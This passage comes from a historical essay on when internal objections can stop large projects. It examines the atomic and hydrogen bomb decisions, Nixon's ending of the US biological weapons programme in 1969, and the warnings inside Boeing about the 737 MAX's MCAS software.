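The version of 17 July asked for less. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding, but he could have met all these requests and still bombed Hiroshima.

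By that date the project had passed its last technical hurdle, because the plutonium bomb had exploded successfully in the Trinity test in New Mexico the day before. Truman was already in Europe for the Potsdam conference with Churchill and Stalin. Neither he nor Stimson saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. The petition may still have harmed its signers. Officials later drew up lists of them, marked each person "Important" or "Not Important", and often recorded when their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that the lists were for retaliation, though he infers this from the lists alone.

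One late objection did succeed. Stimson wanted to spare Kyoto, Japan's former capital, which Groves wanted to bomb first. He raised the matter again with Truman on 24 July, when military preparations were almost complete, and Truman agreed emphatically. Groves still complained about this "interference" in the 1960s. Unlike the Chicago scientists, Stimson was Groves's superior and could speak to the president in person. He also wanted a different target, not a halt, and the air force had other cities to choose from, so the change caused no delay.

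Truman's next journal entry suggests that he might have been open to more than this. On 25 July he wrote that the target would be "a purely military one" and not women and children. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, takes this as a sincere misunderstanding, though he says most scholars disagree. Bernstein and Richard Frank have argued that Truman either failed to grasp the power of the bomb or deceived himself. If Wellerstein is right, a plain statement of how many civilians would die might have moved Truman more than the scientists' arguments about an arms race, provided it reached him at Potsdam.

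### Did the money or the war decide it?

Officials worried about the money. The War Department had hidden the project's funding in other budgets, and in February 1945 the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, explained how. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, described getting the funds from Congress while keeping the secret as "a constant problem". Byrnes, in the memorandum that put the cost near $2 billion, predicted relentless investigation and criticism if the project failed. Szilard later recalled that when they met in May, Byrnes asked how Congress could be expected to pay for more atomic research if it saw no results from the money already spent. Byrnes's views mattered because he was Truman's representative on the Interim Committee and became secretary of state in July.

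This is good evidence that past spending created pressure to finish the bomb and show that it worked, but weaker evidence that it created pressure to drop the bomb on a city. The Trinity test had already shown that the effort "was not an expensive failure", as Anders put it in *Who Approved the Trinity Test* (1988), and a public demonstration would have shown this to Congress and everyone else. Someone whose only aim was to justify the $2 billion could therefore have accepted Franck's proposal. But if Japan had kept fighting after a demonstration, the administration would have had to explain to the families of dead soldiers why it had held back a weapon that worked.

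That would have been a real exit cost, but it came from the war. If Japan had surrendered in June, the United States would have spent the same money but had no enemy left to use the bomb against. The government also seems very unlikely to have hesitated longer if the war had gone on and the bomb had cost a tenth as much. American aircraft were already burning Japanese cities with ordinary bombs, as Franck and colleagues noted when they doubted that the new weapon would add much.

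Truman's behaviour fits this too. At the April briefing, Groves was relieved to see that the new president showed no concern about the funds. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready ahead of schedule. Japan first offered to surrender that day, and Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, saying that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Two attacks had arguably justified the spending by then, so his order does not completely rule out the money as an influence before Hiroshima. But it shows that he could hold back an expensive weapon once the military reason for it had weakened.

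Historians disagree about whether Truman made a decision at all. Bernstein thinks Truman "never questioned" the assumption that the bomb would be used. Robert Norris describes Truman's role as choosing not to override existing plans. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made a real decision, and Alperovitz gives great weight to American hopes that the bomb would impress the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive (2017) sides with the view that Truman later claimed more responsibility than the record supports, because he had mostly agreed to what Stimson, Groves and others had already settled. Groves said there was never a formal paper ordering the use of the bomb on a given date.

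If Bernstein and Norris are right, the lack of a formal decision was a large part of the objectors' problem. They needed someone to stop a plan that would otherwise go ahead, and no one in authority had a set time to consider whether it should. Compton, who attended the Interim Committee's meetings, remembered that use of the bomb seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the start, according to another page of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. An objector in 1943 might have faced the same assumption, though far less money had been spent by then. Secrecy would also have been an obstacle, because it kept most of the project's scientists from knowing the plans.

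### The advice of October 1949

Objectors to the hydrogen bomb had a clear moment to intervene. The weapon would use an atomic explosion to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fused, and its power would have no obvious upper limit. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos during the war, had worked for years on a version called the Super without finding a workable design. Research was continuing on a small scale when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Supporters of the Super then demanded a much larger effort.

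The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee what to do. The committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. By almost any measure of commitment, the project was still at an early stage. The government had no production plants for the new weapon, no significant contracts and no delivery date, and it had not publicly promised to build the weapon.

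Several of the people involved took a different position than they had in 1945. Oppenheimer and Fermi, who had then seen no alternative to military use, now opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. So did James Conant, who had sat on the Interim Committee. Lawrence, their colleague on the scientific panel, lobbied for the new weapon. Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, now belonged to the General Advisory Committee. He was abroad during the meeting but had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect, yet could not conclude that the country should hold back. The difference between the two episodes is therefore not that the same doubters spoke earlier the second time.

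The committee's report of 30 October recommended making more atomic material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use, so it was not pacifist. The members thought an imaginative and concerted effort on the Super had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". They still agreed that it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort at that moment, and said they hoped someone would find a way to avoid developing the weapon.

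The members disagreed about how firmly to refuse. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex that said the United States should never produce such a bomb. They argued that it was so destructive that using it would slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought the United States could set an example and place some limit on total war by declining to build it. They believed that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

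Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the minority annex, in which they used even stronger moral language and called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they made the American refusal conditional on the Soviet response. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and could then respond. This gave Truman a way to wait without promising to give up the weapon for good, though he would have had to accept some delay if the Soviet Union was already at work.

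### Why the early advice lost

Unlike the Chicago scientists in 1945, the committee had an official channel to the president, and its advice reached him. Three of the five atomic energy commissioners also opposed an immediate programme. The other two, Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean, favoured development, and Strauss wrote to Truman himself to argue for it. Teller and Lawrence found allies in the military and in Congress, including Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the president that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not.

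Truman could therefore choose among expert advisers, some of whom were telling him what he already had strong political reasons to believe. On 1 November another senator, Edwin Johnson, revealed on television that scientists were trying to make a much more powerful bomb, which made a secret technical choice public. The Communists had just won the civil war in China, and Truman's opponents were accusing his administration of weakness. If he had turned down the weapon and the Soviet Union had then tested one, he would have had to defend that decision to the country.

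Truman asked the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, the secretary of defense, Louis Johnson, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, David Lilienthal, to advise him. They gave him their recommendation on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Lilienthal, who still had serious doubts, tried to explain them. R. Gordon Arneson, who had been secretary of the Interim Committee in 1945 and now worked for Acheson, later recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said yes, replied that the United States had no choice. That day Truman announced that the commission would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, and in March he approved a larger programme.

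This case qualifies the timing claim. The organization had committed very little to the project, but it could lose a great deal to a rival by declining it. The earlier arithmetic set the value of stopping before a project starts at zero, on the assumption that nothing would happen if the organization left the project alone. Truman and his military advisers thought instead that the Soviet Union might gain a decisive advantage if the United States did nothing. An estimated loss of that size raises the threshold for objectors just as a contract penalty does, and it can do so before the organization has spent any money. A president can sometimes renounce a class of weapons on his own, as Richard Nixon later did with biological weapons, but Truman did not believe that he could safely do so.

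Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the committee's advice had carried little risk. Even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead, he thought, the United States could have caught up quickly, and its atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, doubted in his memoirs that American restraint would have done any good, because Stalin would have seen it as a trick or as weakness. Soviet work on the weapon had already begun. Sakharov's account is strong evidence that an American example would not have persuaded Stalin, but it does not refute York, whose argument did not depend on Soviet cooperation.

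### A design that worked

Truman had approved a weapon that could not yet be built. In 1950, calculations by Stanislaw Ulam, Cornelius Everett and Fermi showed that the Super would need far more tritium, a rare and costly form of hydrogen, than Teller had supposed, and that even then the reaction would probably die out. The committee's technical doubts were proving sound, but the programme continued, and the Korean War, which began that June, made a halt even less likely.

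Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better approach. It kept the fusion fuel separate from the atomic bomb that set it off, and used radiation from the atomic explosion to compress the fuel before it burned. When the General Advisory Committee and the weapons scientists met at Princeton that June, the idea impressed almost everyone, including Oppenheimer, and the committee supported going ahead. The first full test, on 1 November 1952, released energy equivalent to about 10 million tons of TNT, several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

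Vannevar Bush, who had organized American scientific research during the war, had tried to get that test postponed. He saw Acheson in 1952 and argued that the United States should first seek an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban such tests. He also thought it wrong to hold the test just before a presidential election and leave the next president to deal with the result. His request was narrower than the committee's in 1949, and he had easy access to senior officials, but the test took place three days before the election.

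Oppenheimer explained the change in his view in 1954, at the Atomic Energy Commission's hearing on whether he was a security risk. He called the programme of 1949 "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so one could argue that the country should not want the weapon even if it could have it. He said the design of 1951 was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the issues of what to do with the bomb once the country had it. He doubted that his committee would have written in the same tone in 1949 if it had known what it knew by early 1951.

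Oppenheimer also thought scientists generally behave this way, going ahead with something technically attractive and arguing about what to do with it after they have succeeded. That is close to what Rotblat remembered hearing from his colleagues at Los Alamos, and it suggests that technical progress can weaken opposition through its effect on the objectors as well as on the organization. Oppenheimer had largely stopped objecting by 1951, so nobody had to overrule him.

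Oppenheimer's testimony should be read with caution, however, because his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him. That gave him a strong reason to present it as a technical judgment that he had dropped when the facts changed. Yet the majority annex he signed in 1949 said that the bomb should never be made, and the accompanying report gave the project a better than even chance of success. A better design removes the objection that the project will not work, which people can raise without challenging anyone's patriotism, but it does not answer an objection to killing civilians on that scale. After June 1951, anyone who still opposed the bomb had to rely on the moral and political arguments that Truman had already rejected.

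## The American biological weapons programme, ended in 1969

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended a biological weapons programme that dated from the Second World War and had its own laboratories, factory and stockpiles. In *A Farewell to Germs*, Tucker (2002) studied how Nixon's administration reached this decision, because he thought its reasons could still guide policy after the anthrax letters of 2001. The decision also tests the timing claim, because the objectors succeeded about 25 years into the project, whereas Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb when his government had barely begun to build it.

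### What the government had built

Biological weapons spread living organisms to make people, animals or crops ill. In March 1944 Winston Churchill ordered 500,000 anthrax bombs from the United States as a first instalment. A plant in Indiana was ready to begin production by the summer of 1945, but the war ended before it started. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, described these plans in The New York Review of Books. A more modern plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas made biological weapons from late 1954 until 1969. During the 1950s the programme also developed cluster bombs, each holding 536 small bombs, for attacking Soviet cities with anthrax.

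By 1969 the programme was fairly cheap to run. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the cost of agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year and said the stockpiles came to pounds, not tons. He presumably meant agents for use against people, because the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, recorded 16 tons a year of wheat rust, a crop disease, at a cost of $800,000. All these agents decayed in storage, so the government had to keep replacing them.

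### Objections under Kennedy and Johnson

Meselson first objected in 1963, as a summer consultant to the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. His superiors assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about the subject, so he asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick, the army's research centre in Maryland, where a colonel told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons for a strategic attack.

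Meselson thought the best reason to end the programme was that if the United States developed a cheap weapon of mass destruction, other countries could copy it. The United States was one of the few countries that could afford nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction expensive.

He wrote papers on the subject, and the agency's director, William Foster, suggested that the White House look into it. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, replied that his staff were too busy and that the agency should do it. Senior officials took more interest when West Germany asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons stored on its territory, but the biological programme continued.

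In December 1966 President Johnson's Science Advisory Committee proposed a smaller step, a declaration that the United States would never use biological weapons first. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, told him that the risks of large-scale use were essentially impossible to predict, and that the committee could think of no scenario in which the weapons had significant military value. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints Hornig's memoranda but doubts that the committee evaluated the weapons seriously, noting that military tests at the time were showing that delivery systems could cover large areas.

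More than 5,000 scientists and physicians, including 127 members of the National Academy of Sciences, petitioned Johnson in February 1967. They asked for a White House study of the whole policy, an end to the use of chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam, and a promise not to start chemical or biological warfare. Hornig again recommended a statement. Johnson neither approved nor rejected the options at the end of Hornig's memorandum, but he had his staff explore possible wording. The Joint Chiefs objected that a public statement would take away options the president should keep, and in May the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, advised against making one.

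Neither Hornig nor the petitioners had asked Johnson to close the programme. Even so, they could not get him to promise publicly not to use biological weapons first, although McNamara and the under secretary of state had both agreed with such a statement when Hornig first proposed it.

### The review of 1969

Nixon took office in January 1969. On 30 April his secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of them to grow (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). Much of the public anger was about chemicals, especially the tear gas and herbicides American forces were using in Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, the new national security adviser, ordered the review on 28 May.

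Laird's own department was late with its contribution, and Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Meanwhile, on 26 August, Britain presented a draft treaty against biological warfare at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Charles Yost, the American representative at the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would face considerable difficulty if the American position remained unsettled.

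The Science Advisory Committee now went much further than it had in 1966. In a study finished that summer, it recommended giving up all offensive biological weapons, ending their procurement and destroying the stockpiles. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed this on 22 October and urged Kissinger to complete the review quickly.

Kissinger's staff set out four options for a meeting of senior officials on 30 October. The government could keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons, keep only incapacitating weapons, do only offensive and defensive research, or do only defensive research. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" and that keeping them would do unacceptable political damage. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs favoured defensive research only. The officials nevertheless sent the options paper back for several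 changes, including a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research, according to minutes released by the Nixon Library (2019). The State Department's staff advised Secretary William Rogers to support Laird's position.

Nixon opened the council's meeting on 18 November by calling biological and chemical warfare "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". Wheeler argued for keeping the weapons. He said that they cost little, that nobody could easily verify what an enemy had, and that it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to an attack. Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years.

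DuBridge doubted that the weapons were any use for retaliation. An attack might take two weeks to be detected and retaliation another two, and nobody knew how far the disease would spread. Later in the meeting Wheeler conceded that the chiefs cared less about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they would like a minimal programme directed towards defence.

Defense Secretary Laird, whose department owned the biological weapons, was asking to give them up. He wanted to renounce biological warfare partly to save chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He complained that opponents of biological weapons also attacked chemical ones, and he thought the country was close to losing its chemical capability.

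Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States renounced all biological warfare, limited its programme to defensive research and began planning to dispose of its stocks. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation, and his promise not to use them first did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

### How much Meselson contributed

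In 1963 Meselson was clearly an insider, a paid government consultant with a top secret clearance. By 1969 his influence depended more on his friendship with Kissinger, whom he had got to know over lunches at Harvard. After Nixon chose Kissinger as national security adviser, the two ran into each other at Boston airport, and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a classified session. He had better access than many officials, but unlike the agencies, he had no vote in the review.

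Meselson calls his argument about cheap weapons unbeatable. Kissinger's staff noted that biological weapons were relatively inexpensive and that virtually any industrial nation could make the agents. But neither they nor Kissinger, in his options paper for Nixon, gave this as a reason to stop. They cited political drawbacks and doubts about military value. Wampler reports that Meselson's studies for Kissinger also covered the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness, so he may have strengthened those doubts. But the Science Advisory Committee had expressed similar doubts in 1966, and Laird also wanted the outcome Nixon chose in November 1969. Nixon would probably have made the same decision without Meselson.

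Tucker's *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives more weight to the fear of cheap weapons. He finds it plausible that American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". On that view, Nixon wanted other governments to think that biological weapons had little military value, although secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. The declassified papers don't fit this view well, because officials also doubted the weapons' military value when they wrote to one another in secret. The trials don't contradict those doubts, since a weapon can kill a great many people and still add little for a country that has nuclear weapons.

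Political pressure probably explains why the review took place when it did. Laird said he requested it because he expected criticism, and Tucker thinks anger over herbicides in Vietnam probably influenced Nixon too. Congress was also acting, and its own restrictions on biological agents were approved on 19 November, the day after the council met, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). Nixon saw the decision as an achievement. He had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have managed it because he lacked the confidence of the public and of world leaders.

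Meselson seems to have had more influence on a smaller decision about toxins. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, though chemists can also make some of them. Officials disagreed about whether Nixon's announcement covered them. The American stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making toxins by either method. Laird's department would have allowed only chemical production, and Meselson remembers that the State Department wanted to give up toxins entirely.

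Meselson says that Kissinger recommended the middle position but telephoned a mutual friend on the night of the decision to find a copy of Meselson's paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* Nixon then renounced toxins however they were made, as Meselson wanted. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon. In that section, Meselson had quoted a question from a *Washington Post* editorial about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas, but the comparison was still embarrassing.

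This story depends on Meselson's memory at 94, which may be unreliable, since in the same interview he mistakenly says that Ronald Reagan proposed an anti-missile treaty in the 1960s. The basic sequence is plausible, because the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists both the paper, from January 1970, and a *Washington Post* editorial of 9 January, and Nixon issued the decision on 20 February. If Meselson is right about the reason, his long technical argument mattered less than a short political one he had borrowed from a newspaper.

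### Why 25 years of investment did not prevent the halt

Nixon, Kissinger and Laird had not started the programme, so they could end it without admitting a mistake of their own. This resembles Guenzel's finding that companies became less attached to costly acquisitions once the chief executive who had made them left. Nixon was not completely new to the subject, having been Eisenhower's vice president when Pine Bluff began production. The change of leaders probably made the programme easier to end, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Johnson had also inherited the programme and did not end it. Laird's attitude may have mattered as much, since he asked for a review, whereas McNamara had been unwilling to press the Joint Chiefs for even a statement.

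The review also made the question harder to avoid. In 1967 Johnson could leave a memorandum unanswered and the programme would continue. In 1969 each agency had to choose among written options before a scheduled meeting with the president, and the British draft treaty required a response. Kissinger's staff pointed out that the United States could support that draft only if it limited itself to defensive research.

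The government had also stopped replenishing its biological stocks until the review was over. Because the agents decayed, each month of delay shrank the usable stockpile, so supporters of the programme could no longer win simply by postponing the decision. But objectors can still lose after a review, as the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 did.

The biggest difference from 1949 was that the country seemed to lose very little by stopping. Truman had feared that the Soviet Union would gain a decisive advantage if he held back. Nixon's advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, so they could present renunciation as good for the United States. They also thought they could reverse it. The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger's notes for the October meeting,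 suggested that the country could quickly produce agents again, with research continuing and the existing plant kept ready.

In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, most of the 25 years of spending was a sunk cost, and the exit cost was low. Completion would not soon have brought a large benefit, because the military would have had to keep replacing its stocks indefinitely. Kissinger's staff even thought that keeping a full capability would mean expanding the existing programmes. The programme therefore committed the people deciding its future much less than its age suggests. This makes it a weaker counterexample to the timing claim than it first appears, but it does show that an objector should not assume a long-established project cannot be stopped.

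### What continued after the decision

Defensive research continued, and Nixon's order allowed scientists to study offensive uses when they needed to know what to defend against. In July 1970 Laird planned to cut the research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million and to hand the army's biological laboratories at Fort Detrick and the production plant at Pine Bluff to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The transfer would make a quick return to production much harder. In 1972 the United States joined more than 100 countries in signing a convention that banned the possession of biological weapons but permitted defensive research.

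The Central Intelligence Agency did not fully comply with Nixon's decision. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that it had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks that such revelations, and the difficulty of telling defensive research from offensive, led Soviet officials to suspect that the Americans had never stopped. In Wampler's view, this suspicion probably helped to motivate the Soviet Union's own programme. In 1979 that programme released anthrax at Sverdlovsk, the deadliest accident in any biological weapons programme of the Cold War.

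## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2011 to 2019

By 1969 the American biological weapons programme was about 25 years old, yet the government could end it without losing much. Boeing was in nearly the opposite position with the 737 MAX, a version of its best-selling airliner with larger engines. Within months of launching the aircraft in 2011, long before the design was finished, the company made a customer a promise that would make some safety changes expensive. Employees raised doubts at several points over the next seven years. Two of the aircraft then crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

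*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed account of those doubts. It is the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The investigators knew what had failed and could look for earlier mentions of it, while Boeing's engineers had to pick the same problems out of many others. Certification alone produced 88 formal papers on particular issues, none of them specifically about the software involved in the crashes.

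### The promise of 2011

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, promising that its engines would use up to 15% less fuel. James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees in January 2011 that he didn't think Boeing would put new engines on the 737, and that the right answer was probably a completely new aircraft towards the end of the decade.

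In spring 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned the company that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing then dropped its plan to develop a new aircraft and decided to put new engines on the existing 737. A new aircraft would have cost about $10 billion to develop, by one analyst's estimate, and the re-engined 737 only about $3 billion. Boeing announced the re-engined 737 on 30 August 2011, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

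Airlines save money if pilots can move from one version of an aircraft to the next without simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX, agreeing to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest if the FAA required simulator training for pilots coming from the previous 737. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the House Committee put the possible cost to Boeing at between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

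This was an unusual exit cost, a future loss that comes from changing course. Boeing would have paid it only if the regulator decided that pilots needed simulator training, not if the company cancelled the aircraft. The contract therefore gave Boeing a reason to resist anything that made such a decision more likely.

The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken roughly 7% to 8% of the profit on a Southwest aircraft, a substantial but not ruinous loss. Boeing had more to lose because it was also telling other airlines that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course. It announced this publicly in July 2014, although the FAA was still questioning the assumption and did not rule on it for another two years. In February 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that a simulator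 requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators.

### Software that Boeing preferred not to call new

The 737 sits low to the ground, so the larger engines did not fit in the old position under the wings. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft flew. When the nose was at a steep angle to the oncoming air, engine thrust could push it up further, and the wings might lose lift. In a manoeuvre required for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly.

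Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed the angle was too steep, this software moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

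The FAA might ask for more training for an unfamiliar system. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open risks and design questions. One was whether Boeing could limit the extra training to 16 hours, with no simulator, and he cited a change related to MCAS as a reason for concern. Around the same time, a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, but to keep using the name MCAS internally. According to their minutes, emphasizing it as "a new function" might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

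Boeing denies that it hid the software. One of its senior lawyers told the House Committee in a September 2020 letter that employees had repeatedly identified MCAS by name to regulators and customers, and had expressly called it new. The committee's staff accept that the FAA received such information and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim, but they object to how Boeing presented it. A joint review by several aviation authorities similarly found that the FAA knew of MCAS but had received the details in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another. Boeing did tell the regulator that the software existed, but its employees had written down a financial reason for making it seem unremarkable.

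### Warnings before certification

The earliest warning came from a simulator test on 1 November 2012, about 14 months after the launch. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Nobody seems to have asked for a specific change because of the test, but more pilot training was an obvious response and would have endangered the promise to Southwest.

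From 2015 to 2018 Boeing repeated the result in at least six versions of an internal document. The document gave four seconds as the typical reaction time and 10 seconds as a slow one, which may be why the result caused so little alarm. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result and later said it had no duty to share the document. The House Committee agrees that no rule required disclosure but calls the omission inexcusable.

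A week after the test, a design memo included a light to warn pilots if MCAS failed to activate. Boeing dropped the light. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of the commercial aircraft division, testified in 2019 that an existing light for Speed Trim failures already served this purpose. The dropped light would not have shown that MCAS was activating by mistake, but pilots would at least have learned from it that the system existed.

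In early 2013 an engineer asked for the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate of speed that can be checked against the measured speed. Boeing had already installed it on the 787. Managers refused because of the expense and because the addition might have led to simulator training. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, described the rejection of this and other safety proposals in a complaint that reached the press in October 2019, after both crashes. The House Committee also cites Boeing emails about synthetic airspeed from 26 February 2013, so his account does not depend only on memory. It is harder to know whether the change would have prevented either crash.

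On 17 December 2015, a Boeing employee asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA, or angle of attack, is the angle the sensor measures). The employee was an authorized representative, one of the Boeing staff whom the FAA permits to check compliance on its behalf. The obvious remedy was to make MCAS compare both sensors, but this would have meant redesigning and retesting the software, and Boeing left MCAS relying on a single sensor.

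Boeing did redesign MCAS three months later, for another reason. On 30 March 2016, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, approved a version that could move the tail surface further at low speeds. The engineers could have reconsidered the single sensor then, since they were already changing the software. But Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Within hours of the approval, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

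More questions followed a test flight that June in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's adjustments. On 15 June an adviser to the authorized representatives asked what would happen if the sensor reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", which was wrong. The next day another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety or certification issue. A colleague answered that he did not think so, but added that a pilot could end up fighting MCAS and get the aircraft badly out of balance, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

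These questions went to fellow engineers and test pilots, who gave technical answers. There is no record of anyone saying in 2016 that a second sensor would cost too much. The representatives also didn't take their doubts to the FAA, although they were supposed to represent its interests. Some may have been afraid to. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

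### A request to stop the factory

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May. Ed Pierson was a senior supervisor at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing built the aircraft. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737. He wrote, "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," and said that pressure to keep to the schedule was harming quality and safety.

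Campbell met Pierson five weeks later. Pierson says he told Campbell that the armed forces would temporarily halt production over problems like these, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." A halt would have delayed deliveries when Boeing was trying to build aircraft faster. Boeing kept raising output and brought back retired employees to help.

Pierson's email shows what worried him before anyone had died. The evidence for Campbell's reply is weaker, because it comes from Pierson's testimony to Congress in December 2019, after both crashes. Pierson also had a different objection from the engineers. Pausing the factory would not have changed MCAS, and the faulty sensor on the Indonesian aircraft was a reconditioned part that a mechanic had fitted the day before the crash. His request is good evidence of how Boeing treated a late objection, but it is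 not clear that granting it would have prevented the crashes.

### After the first crash

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea after MCAS, acting on false readings, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. The crash was strong evidence that the aircraft was dangerous. But admitting a mistake had also become harder, because about 200 of the aircraft were in service and Boeing was still delivering more.

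Boeing's bulletin to pilots on 6 November did not mention MCAS. The company described the software to airlines four days later, after some of them had asked about it, and began work on a fix. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

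The two organizations then disagreed about training. On 30 January 2019 Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid. It argued that the software did "not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". For the revised system, it proposed Level A training, which pilots can complete by reading printed material. This was less than the computer-based Level B training the FAA had approved for the MAX before the crash.

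The FAA replied on 1 March that Level A might not be enough and that Boeing was proceeding "at risk", meaning it might have to change its plans later. This objection came from a regulator, not an insider, but it shows that the promise about training still influenced Boeing after 189 deaths. Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

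Boeing eventually conceded most of these points. Its revised MCAS uses both sensors and cannot activate repeatedly, and in January 2020 the company recommended simulator training. The changes were therefore feasible, though Boeing had far more time and reason to make them after regulators grounded the MAX.

### Whether later warnings fared worse

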